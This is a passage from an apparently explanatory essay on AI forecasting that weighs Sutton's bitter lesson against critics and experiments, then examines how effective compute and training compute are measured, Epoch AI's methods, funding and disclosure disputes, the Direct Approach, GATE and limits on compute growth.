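Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI researchers had moved human knowledge elsewhere rather than removing it. His main example is convolution, which designers use because they know an object can appear anywhere in a picture. He thought that making a network learn this for itself would increase the resources needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the rest of the architecture and the training procedure, and they label the data.

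Brooks points to a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recover an object's real colour from the pixels. Brooks says that engineers who fix this by collecting and labelling more images are building in knowledge just as much as if they had programmed colour recognition directly.

The two men disagree less about convolution than they seem to, since Sutton lists it among what modern vision systems still use. The point about labels is harder to answer, because the methods Sutton calls winners contain a great deal of human knowledge if knowledge that arrives through the training data counts.

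Brooks also disputed the premise about prices, reporting that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Prices have improved faster than that. Epoch AI's figures of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and 3.5-fold growth in cost imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year. They also imply that more than three-quarters of the growth in compute, counted in orders of magnitude, has come from bigger budgets. Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect budgets to keep rising, so a forecaster needs a separate argument for that.

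den Hengst (2019) makes a more practical objection, that work on specific applications produced the datasets and much of the funding that general methods later relied on. He also records that Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, had posted his own response by late April 2019. Welling's research, as the podcast TWIML AI describes it, includes networks with geometric structure built in.

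Work of that kind allows a direct test of Sutton's argument, because he names symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. Supporters of built-in structure usually argue that it reduces the data needed for training. If a network's design guarantees that rotating a molecule won't change its predicted energy, the network doesn't have to learn this from examples. Critics usually reply that this advantage disappears with enough data and compute.

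*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that has the symmetries of three-dimensional space built in. Both had to predict how simulated rigid objects would move and collide. When data was limited, the standard transformer could catch up by training on rotated and shifted copies of the same scenes, given enough passes through them. But at every compute budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the transformer with built-in symmetries performed better, by a similar factor.

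Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. The more symmetry a network had built in, the faster its error fell as compute grew. Suppose the plain network's loss is F₁ × C^(−γ₁) and the symmetric network's is F₂ × C^(−γ₂). To match a symmetric network trained with compute C, the plain one needs more compute by a factor of

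(F₁/F₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, C cancels and built-in symmetry is worth a fixed multiple of compute, as P2 requires. If γ₂ is, say, 20% larger than γ₁, the multiple grows about 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. In that case the built-in human knowledge becomes more valuable with scale, which is the reverse of Sutton's third premise.

Both studies are small. Brehmer and colleagues' largest compute budget was about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh stopped enlarging their models when one 40-gigabyte chip ran out of memory. Both teams also chose problems whose symmetries physicists know exactly, and nobody has a comparable list of symmetries for language. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of a leading protein-folding model had dropped built-in symmetry after finding no benefit from it. The results refute a blanket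 rule against building in structure, but they offer little support for hand-building knowledge into a general reasoner.

### Cases chosen in hindsight

Sutton chose four cases, which he introduces as some of the most prominent, in 2019, after their outcomes were known. He doesn't count the compute-intensive methods that failed or the hand-built ones still in use, so his cases can't establish how often general methods win. The argument also risks being circular, because a researcher who sees a method succeed at scale may conclude afterwards that it must have been general.

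*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of AI methods for structured data, criticizes both sides for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations, and says that controlled experiments are still missing.

Some evidence goes beyond Sutton's list. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, that found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. The study does not rely on a selection of famous successes, but what researchers chose to work on is only indirect evidence of what worked. The article also describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to that field.

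Moalla and colleagues ran a closer test in 2026, using proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Many teams in this field build elaborate workflows that control when a model plans, how it splits up a theorem and which part it sends to which specialised prover. In the h1 system, a model edits a proof, reads the error messages and submits the result to a checker, without any such workflow. If the checker rejects the proof, the model writes a summary of what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or its budget runs out.

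h1 solved 598 of 672 university competition problems at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which used the same underlying model but assigns separate agents to the lemmas of a planned proof, solved 597 at $1.47, with four attempts and informal proofs to start from. This supports Sutton's argument with a case he did not choose, but the team that built h1 made the comparison, and it concerns inference compute, so it is not evidence about training.

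The same experiments also support Brooks. On a set of 100 problems, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple loop but overtook it in h1 on the same budget, because h1 let Gemini use its tools more efficiently. People designed that interface to help the model work with Lean, but left the model to decide how to prove theorems.

### Is the transformer a counterexample?

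The transformer is hard to reconcile with a reading of Sutton that contrasts human insight with compute. It was a human idea that changed the course of the field, and researchers invented it with very little compute. Nearly every leading language model since has used a version of it.

The transformer's design contains almost no knowledge of language. Older recurrent networks read a text one token after another, and each step can't start until the one before is finished. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that perform many operations in parallel. Gwern thinks the main advantage is efficiency, and that recurrent networks would probably have worked as well with much more compute. If he is right, the transformer replaced them because it made better use of compute, and a forecaster can include the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency in the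 forecast.

Even a plain transformer has some built-in structure. Brehmer and colleagues point out that without information about word order, it treats its input as an unordered set, which happened to match one of the symmetries of their physics problem. But this is knowledge about the form of a problem, which is much more general than a list of phonemes.

The transformer fits Sutton's lesson, because he wants people to build in methods that can discover things and leave out what people have already discovered. But forecasters cannot use the lesson to predict how often such inventions will arrive. This hardly matters if the strong scaling hypothesis is right, since researchers already have an architecture that scales. Yann LeCun and François Chollet are among those who doubt that current architectures are enough.

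### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people have used Sutton's essay to justify scaling up language models, but Sutton himself is not convinced that these models follow the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models are a way of using massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the text on the internet and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

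Sutton's main complaint is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He argues that it has no goal outside itself and that, once in use, it doesn't change in response to unexpected events. An animal learns continually by acting and seeing the consequences.

Patel replied that a language model can be the starting point for learning from experience, because text gives it a reasonable first guess at how to tackle a problem. The model therefore succeeds some of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after such training. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by observing it. The h1 proofs don't settle this disagreement, because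 they also come from mathematics, where a computer can check every answer.

Sutton accepted that people could start from human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this had always turned out badly because they become locked into the first approach. Go, his favourite example, is less clear-cut, because DeepMind's AlphaGo learned partly from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero later surpassed it without using human games. AlphaGo's date matters more than AlphaZero's to a forecaster who wants to know when a capability will first appear, even if a method without human knowledge was always going to win eventually.

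Sutton's view of written text as built-in human knowledge is also in some tension with his 2019 essay. There he counted deep learning for speech as a victory for computation and credited it partly to learning from "huge training sets", which consisted of human speech. If recorded speech didn't count as built-in human knowledge then, it isn't obvious why written text should count now. He could reply that a speech recogniser only has to transcribe people, while he wants an intelligent agent to find out things that people don't know. But that argument is about what text can teach and needs evidence beyond the four original cases.

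If Sutton is right about language models, P1 may hold for years and then fail, as useful human text runs out and further compute brings less improvement. Forecasters who extrapolate from language models would then have applied the bitter lesson to the wrong method. Sutton doesn't claim the lesson must hold in future. When Patel asked whether it would still apply once millions of AI researchers could hand-craft solutions, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

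## Effective compute and what the definition assumes

Forecasters need to know how much larger a training run would have to be to match the gain from a better method. Sutton's ranking doesn't provide this, so they try to measure it with effective compute.

### The exchange rate

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact definition of compute-equivalent gain. It compares an old training method with a new one, where "method" covers everything except the amount of compute: the architecture, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and the balance between model size and data. If the old method produces a model with C FLOP and the new method produces an equally good one with C/f FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is f.

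Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain in training methods since a reference year. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses methods three times as efficient as that year's, it counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The gain is how far the capability curve shifts to the left, but experimenters often measure the vertical distance between the curves, which is how much the new method lowers the loss at equal compute. They convert this distance into a horizontal shift using the slope of the curve, which is shallow. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a method that lowers the loss by 5% is equivalent to a 2.8-fold increase in compute, and a measurement error of 0.5% in the loss changes the estimated gain by about 10%.

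Another approach compares existing models. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) looks for cases where a small model with an enhancement beats a larger model without it. If the larger model used ten times the training compute, the enhancement is equivalent to at least a tenfold increase in training compute on that test.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of image classifiers and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute. But AlexNet's creators had trained it for 90 passes through the data, and after 62 passes it was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. So the figure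 depends partly on how efficiently the older network was trained.

### Curves that are not parallel

The curves for Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's plain and symmetric networks were not parallel, so no single multiplier could relate them. The same can happen with any two methods. Suppose the old method's error falls as a × C^(−α) and the new method's as b × C^(−β). To match an old run of C FLOP, the new method needs

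(b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

FLOP. Dividing C by this amount gives the gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is constant only if the exponents are equal. With α/β = 0.8, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the gain about 2.5-fold. An unchanged innovation with a gain of 3 at 10²³ FLOP would therefore have a gain of about 7.5 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

In that formula, C is the compute of the old method, but a forecaster usually knows the compute of the new run. Effective compute is proportional to the new run's actual compute raised to the power β/α. With the same exponents, a hundredfold increase in actual compute produces a 316-fold increase in effective compute. An analyst who divides out the hundredfold increase would credit the remaining factor of 3.2 to better algorithms, although the developer only used more compute.

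In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, the recurrent networks it displaced, grows with compute. The fitted exponents are 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. Their ratio is 0.72, so each hundredfold increase in compute raises the transformer's advantage about 3.6-fold.

The gain from an algorithmic change can also shrink and then grow as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of as Kaplan and colleagues had. If Hoffmann's fitted law is true, as the formula assumes, the benefit is a factor of about 2.6 for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, negligible at 10¹⁹, and a factor of about 7 at 10²³, so someone who tested the change only at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have rejected it.

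### One number for every task

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute available to the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth in training compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The efficiency gain was measured on networks that classify photographs, but the largest run in OpenAI's data trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go. Multiplying the two figures therefore assumes that efficiency improved as much for Go as it did for classifying photographs.

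Hernandez and Brown say it is unclear how far their trend extends to other tasks. They found faster gains in machine translation, Go and the video game Dota, so the borrowed number was probably too low in this case.

The problem is worse for language models, because some of the most useful changes hardly affect pre-training loss, the usual measure. Training a model to follow instructions makes it far more helpful, and a user might prefer it to a model many times larger that lacks this training. But as Gundlach and colleagues point out, such training doesn't make pre-training more efficient, so pre-training loss doesn't capture the gain. Loss also depends on the text used to test the model and on how that text is split into tokens, so it is a poor measure of improvements in data or tokenisation.

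Counting improvements made after pre-training raises estimates of effective compute a good deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts GPT-4's effective training compute at 100,000 to a million times GPT-2's, and closer to ten million times when it includes those improvements.

Strictly, an innovation has a separate gain for each task, and a single figure is an average over whichever tasks the analyst chose. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and think the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. If that happened, effective compute measured on coding and optimisation tests would be a poor predictor of when AI will transform the economy, which is the date Open Philanthropy wanted to estimate.

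### Do successive gains multiply?

Efficiency gains necessarily multiply for complete methods measured against a fixed target. If method B needs half the compute of method A, and method C needs a third of the compute of B, then C needs a sixth of the compute of A. Multiplying gains is unreliable when researchers measure components separately or measure successive methods against different targets.

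Gundlach and colleagues measured the gain from each of several components of a modern transformer by replacing it with an older alternative. The separate gains from four of these components multiplied to 3.55×, but replacing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33×. From LSTMs to the modern transformer, the product of the separate estimates was 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×.

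They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it, so testing it in a modern car exaggerates how much the engine alone has improved. Adding up the gains from innovations tested one at a time can therefore overstate progress even if every measurement is right.

Vladimir Nesov objects that many innovations help only the models of their own period, so yearly gains don't accumulate the way falling hardware prices do. If AI developers find a tenfold saving in compute in each of three years, but the first year's saving doesn't help the third year's models, then a developer in the third year has a hundredfold advantage over the original methods. The usual calculation gives a thousandfold advantage.

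Data filtering may be an example. Training on only the best text helps a small model, but a large model needs more text and can run out. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The filter still lets someone train a small model with less compute, but it doesn't help the largest models, which are the ones that matter for forecasting new capabilities.

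The objection is strongest against data tricks and tuning for particular benchmarks. It doesn't apply to transformers, which kept their advantage over LSTMs as models grew, or to the correction to the balance of parameters and data, which became more valuable. Training the old and new methods at today's scale would show how much of a decade's progress has lasted, but nobody is going to use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a network design from 2014.

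### Improvements without a price

The definition also assumes that every innovation only reduces the compute needed for a result, so that enough extra compute would always have achieved the same thing. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, shows one way this assumption fails. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a compressed copy of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% of the original's training compute. This would usually be counted as a gain of about 33-fold.

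If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer with that much compute could not use distillation to get the results of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because there would be no better teacher for the small model to learn from. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach known capabilities, which is catch-up progress, but as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't give access to higher capabilities at the same compute. It therefore shifts the curve to the left only up to the teacher's level of capability.

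Much of the saving also comes from analysts usually counting only the small model's training compute. If training BERT took one unit of compute, training BERT and DistilBERT together took 1.03, so the first student saved nothing overall. With ten such students distilled from one teacher, the total would be 1.3 units, or 0.13 per student, which is about a 7.7-fold gain. The gain from distillation therefore depends on how many students share a teacher.

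A new paradigm causes the opposite problem, because it may do things that the old method could not do with any affordable amount of compute. Tom Davidson describes a hypothetical case in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Three doublings would count as a billionfold increase in old units, although the developer had used only eight times as much compute. Someone measuring efficiency inside the new paradigm might see very little progress over the same period.

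The old method might also level off before it reaches the new one's performance. No amount of compute would then let it catch up, so the gain is undefined (or, loosely, infinite). Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by limiting its scope to cases where developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging systems within the current paradigm. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but the report's dates can't be used to estimate how likely a new paradigm is.

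Some work that companies would pay well for doesn't change the FLOP count. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which reorganises a transformer's calculations to save time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is exactly one. Other valuable changes mainly make training less likely to break down.

### Against which methods?

Effective compute is always measured relative to an earlier method, and if gains depend on scale, the choice of that method can determine how fast progress appears to be. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, because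 mixture-of-experts is about twice as efficient as the dense design at every scale.

Both figures describe the same models. The factor of two may not be constant, since Forethought cites studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts rises with compute. If those studies are right, growth measured against dense transformers is above zero, but it still needn't equal growth measured against LSTMs.

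This matters for P4, the premise that forecasters can estimate how much effective compute a capability requires. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so they can be compared only with effective compute measured against those methods. Leading language models were already transformers by 2020, so a growth rate measured against LSTMs would include reductions in compute relative to a design that developers had already abandoned.

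Compute also needs a fixed definition. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, proposes counting the operations that a dense model would perform at one uniform numerical precision, even when the real system takes shortcuts. Otherwise, when a shortcut halves the work, one analyst may record a twofold gain in efficiency and another a run half the size.

### A remainder, like productivity

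Total factor productivity is a similar quantity in economics. If output grows by 3% and extra labour and capital account for 2 percentage points of that, economists attribute the remaining point to productivity. They don't observe this remainder directly, so it includes measurement errors and the effects of any inputs they left out, as well as better technology.

Algorithmic efficiency is what remains after an analyst subtracts the effect of added compute from an improvement in performance. This remainder can include the compute used to train a teacher model and the labour of people who write training examples. Cunningham and colleagues give algorithmic efficiency the role that technology has in a standard model of economic growth. They add that efficiency and compute are interchangeable only if algorithmic progress is equally large at every scale. Otherwise a 1% improvement in efficiency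 and a 1% increase in compute can have different effects on capability, and a scaling law measures only the effect of compute.

Economists can use market prices to add cars and haircuts into a single total, but there are no agreed weights for adding skill at Go to skill at translation.

The alternatives to effective compute are worse for forecasting. Hernandez and Brown point out that researchers report progress in accuracy, translation scores, game ratings and loss, and that equal steps on one scale can differ greatly in difficulty. Going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%. Effective compute converts all of these into one unit, the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result. The effect of a larger budget or a cheaper chip can be measured in the same unit.

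A crude unit can still be useful because forecasts involve factors of ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in effective compute from pre-training at more than tenfold a year. At that pace, misjudging today's gain by a factor of three moves a forecast date by less than six months. The choice of reference method can matter far more. The LSTM and dense transformer comparisons differ by 63% a year, which compounds to a factor of about 130 over a decade.

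## Epoch AI and the measurement of training compute

Effective compute combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the easier of the two to measure, and most public figures for it come from Epoch AI, which grew out of a single paper.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected training compute figures for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, compared with 15 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. After that, it doubled about every six months. From late 2015, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo, large companies also trained some models with far more compute than the rest, and the compute used for these models doubled every ten months.

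The third trend is the least secure. It rests on 16 models, which the team chose by intuition and then justified with a statistical rule. Its ten-month doubling time means growth of about 2.3-fold a year, less than half the fivefold rate Epoch AI now gives for frontier language models since 2020. Over four years, the faster rate produces about 20 times as much growth. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

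Separating the two groups helped explain why earlier studies disagreed. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months up to 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Both had fitted a single trend to a handful of models.

### Founders and funders

The paper's six authors and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, founded Epoch AI in April 2022. The founders included Marius Hobbhahn, who reran Cotra's code with different inputs. In its launch announcement, Epoch AI said it would study when and how transformative AI might arrive, to inform grant-makers, policymakers and researchers. It had 13 staff by the time of its *2022 impact report*.

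Epoch AI had close ties to Open Philanthropy from the start. Open Philanthropy was already funding Jaime Sevilla, the director, when he wrote the paper, and Tom Davidson was an adviser. Epoch AI's first publications included Anson Ho's explanations of Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors. It later built an online version of Davidson's model of AI takeoff.

Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a first grant to Epoch AI of $1.96 million, from the programme on risks from advanced AI. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, totalling about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with published amounts come to about $2.2 million.

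Epoch AI's data contradicted Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast, despite Epoch's dependence on that funder. John Crox's review used the data to show that Cotra had badly underestimated growth in effective compute. It is harder to rule out that the funding influences what gets measured. A funder that thinks in terms of compute will pay for measurements of compute, and the variables in the compute-centric framing may end up better measured than those in rival framings.

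Epoch AI also does paid work for the companies it studies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. This led to a public dispute over FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems it developed with funding from OpenAI. According to AIChief's *Epoch AI Criticized for Delayed Disclosure of OpenAI Funding*, which relays a TechCrunch report, critics objected that Epoch AI had not disclosed this funding until 20 December 2024.

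Epoch AI's stated policy is to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and to consider whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a project. It says it does not lobby or recommend policies. It also holds some semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The policy doesn't explain the delay in disclosure over FrontierMath. The compute estimates are less open to this kind of complaint because outsiders can download the database and check the method.

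### Estimating a training run

If a developer publishes a model's size and amount of training data, analysts can count the operations using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, they count only the parameters each token passes through. Epoch AI's *Estimation* also works through the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and arrives at 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, within about 10% of the figure OpenAI published in 2018.

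The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

OpenAI said that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image-generating model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day. It didn't give the numerical format. Epoch AI assumes 16-bit arithmetic, for which a V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is

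2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the estimate for iGPT-L would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The numerical format matters more. For another model trained on a V100, Epoch AI estimates that not knowing the format or which of the chip's circuits the developer used could make the result wrong by a factor of four. If iGPT-L's true figure were a quarter of the original estimate, it would be about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

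Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, these margins correspond to about 8 months, 17 months and just over two years of growth.

Two of Epoch AI's conventions affect what its compute figures mean. It counts a low-precision operation the same as a high-precision one, and it records fine-tuning separately from the main training figure. The main figure therefore leaves out more compute as developers use more for post-training.

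### After the laboratories stopped publishing

Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's training compute "speculative" because it had to rely on second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. When there are no such reports, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question.

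When Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, a model with better algorithms will appear to have used more compute than it did. Epoch AI therefore tries to compare models of similar efficiency, but a model's efficiency is usually unknown too when its developer discloses little about it. These estimates also can't serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores (P1), because they depend on that assumption. Epoch AI labels them so that analysts can exclude them.

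Epoch AI had only limited data, as of May 2026, on closed frontier models released after early 2025, according to a footnote in its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In July 2026 it still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same figure appears in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a September 2025 forecasting question about whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. At fivefold growth a year, the record should have risen almost fourfold in the ten months between. Either the largest runs stopped growing or developers did not disclose the larger ones, and it is unclear from public data which happened.

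Epoch AI has therefore turned to things that are harder to hide, such as data centres, power supplies and company accounts. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) starts from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in those two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips, now the usual unit, to 1.7 million (90% interval 1.25 million to 2.2 million). It estimates 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic, with wider relative uncertainty for DeepMind.

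These intervals are far narrower than the one for GPT-4, but they are for a company's total compute rather than the compute used to train one model. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A company can therefore quadruple its total compute without training a larger model.

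### Fivefold a year

Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the total increase over that period as about 10,000-fold.

Epoch AI examined 63 frontier models released since 2018 to see what drove the growth in training compute. The number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year, the length of a run 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Runs can't keep getting longer at that pace. In Epoch AI's model, a run beyond a certain length would be overtaken by a shorter one that started later with better chips and algorithms. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year, through more and faster chips.

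The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 30% utilisation Colossus 2 could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly eight times Grok 4's total. The hardware for a much larger run therefore exists, but SpaceXAI rents part of the site to Anthropic, and neither company has to use its capacity for a single run.

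Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measures data center capacity in GPT-4-scale training runs. The largest site at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and Lee expects one of Microsoft's sites to do over 225 a month by the end of 2027. Capacity would then grow a little over threefold a year, more slowly than the compute used in training runs has been growing.

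### The Direct Approach

Forecasters can use trends in compute to project its growth, but they also need to estimate how much compute transformative AI requires. In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, which bases this estimate on a scaling law instead of Cotra's biological comparisons.

The Direct Approach estimates how much training compute a model would need to write scientific papers so well that an expert would have to read a very long stretch of its text to tell it from a scientist's. Epoch AI considers writing such papers a strong candidate for a task that would be transformative if AI mastered it.

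In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the two terms added to E measure how far a model falls short of a perfect predictor. The larger the shortfall, the more evidence each token gives that a machine wrote the text. The number of tokens an ideal judge needs to recognize this is inversely proportional to the shortfall, and a human judge needs s times as many. For the text to fool a human judge for K tokens, training must therefore reduce the shortfall to a level proportional to s/K.

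Epoch AI chose K and s by polling its own staff. The 80% interval for K runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, compared with roughly 5,600 tokens in a typical paper. The median for s is 53, which Epoch AI calls perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

The answer is extremely sensitive to these guesses. If compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, cutting the shortfall by a factor of x requires x^(1/α) times as many parameters and x^(1/β) times as much data. Epoch AI's central values are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the compute needed grows as x^6.5, and halving the shortfall takes about 90 times as much. The middle 70% of the distribution for s runs from about 10 to 290, and that range alone spreads the compute requirement over more than nine orders of magnitude, compared with thirteen for Cotra's central estimates.

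The method gives a soft upper limit, since other ways to automate research may need less compute than imitating what scientists write. To turn the limit into a best guess, Epoch AI moved the distribution two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, towards 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time. A limit of 10³² FLOP, for instance, becomes an estimate of 10³⁰. Epoch AI then extrapolated spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress, which gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85% by 2050, with a median of 2029. It said these were outputs of a simple model, not its authors' overall views.

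The Direct Approach has an advantage over the anchors because experiments can improve its inputs. Researchers could measure how much text human judges need, but they cannot rerun evolution. However, the calculation takes a law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to internet text and applies it to scientific writing at many orders of magnitude more compute. It also treats writing a convincing paper as equivalent to doing the research, although a model could write up an experiment without being able to run one.

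### GATE

The Direct Approach extrapolates spending growth from past trends. GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI released in 2025, instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile. In the model, more effective compute automates more tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute.

GATE estimates that the optimal investment in AI was already $25 trillion in 2025, a prediction that Epoch AI's own Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho call dubious. Actual capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Edelman and Ho point out that investors don't know what the returns will be, and that GATE barely models the delays that arise when things must be built one after another. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. GATE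 is therefore more useful for showing how large the incentive to invest could become than for predicting how much companies will spend.

### If compute growth slows

The same delays could undermine P3, the premise that forecasters can extrapolate the growth of compute. Edelman and Ho argue that growth will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next, since few would pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. Each round has to wait until the previous project's lead time, the time from planning a new model to deploying it, has passed.

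| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

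They estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, though elsewhere in the article they give eight months. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but they expect lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035.

Lead times can shrink. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. Better forecasts of what AI products will earn would also let investors commit to the next round sooner. And a developer can keep enlarging its training runs for a year or two by taking compute from other uses.

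OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far. It plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But in May 2026 Epoch AI gave another reason to expect a slowdown. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute, and each company's compute was growing faster than the total. If two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

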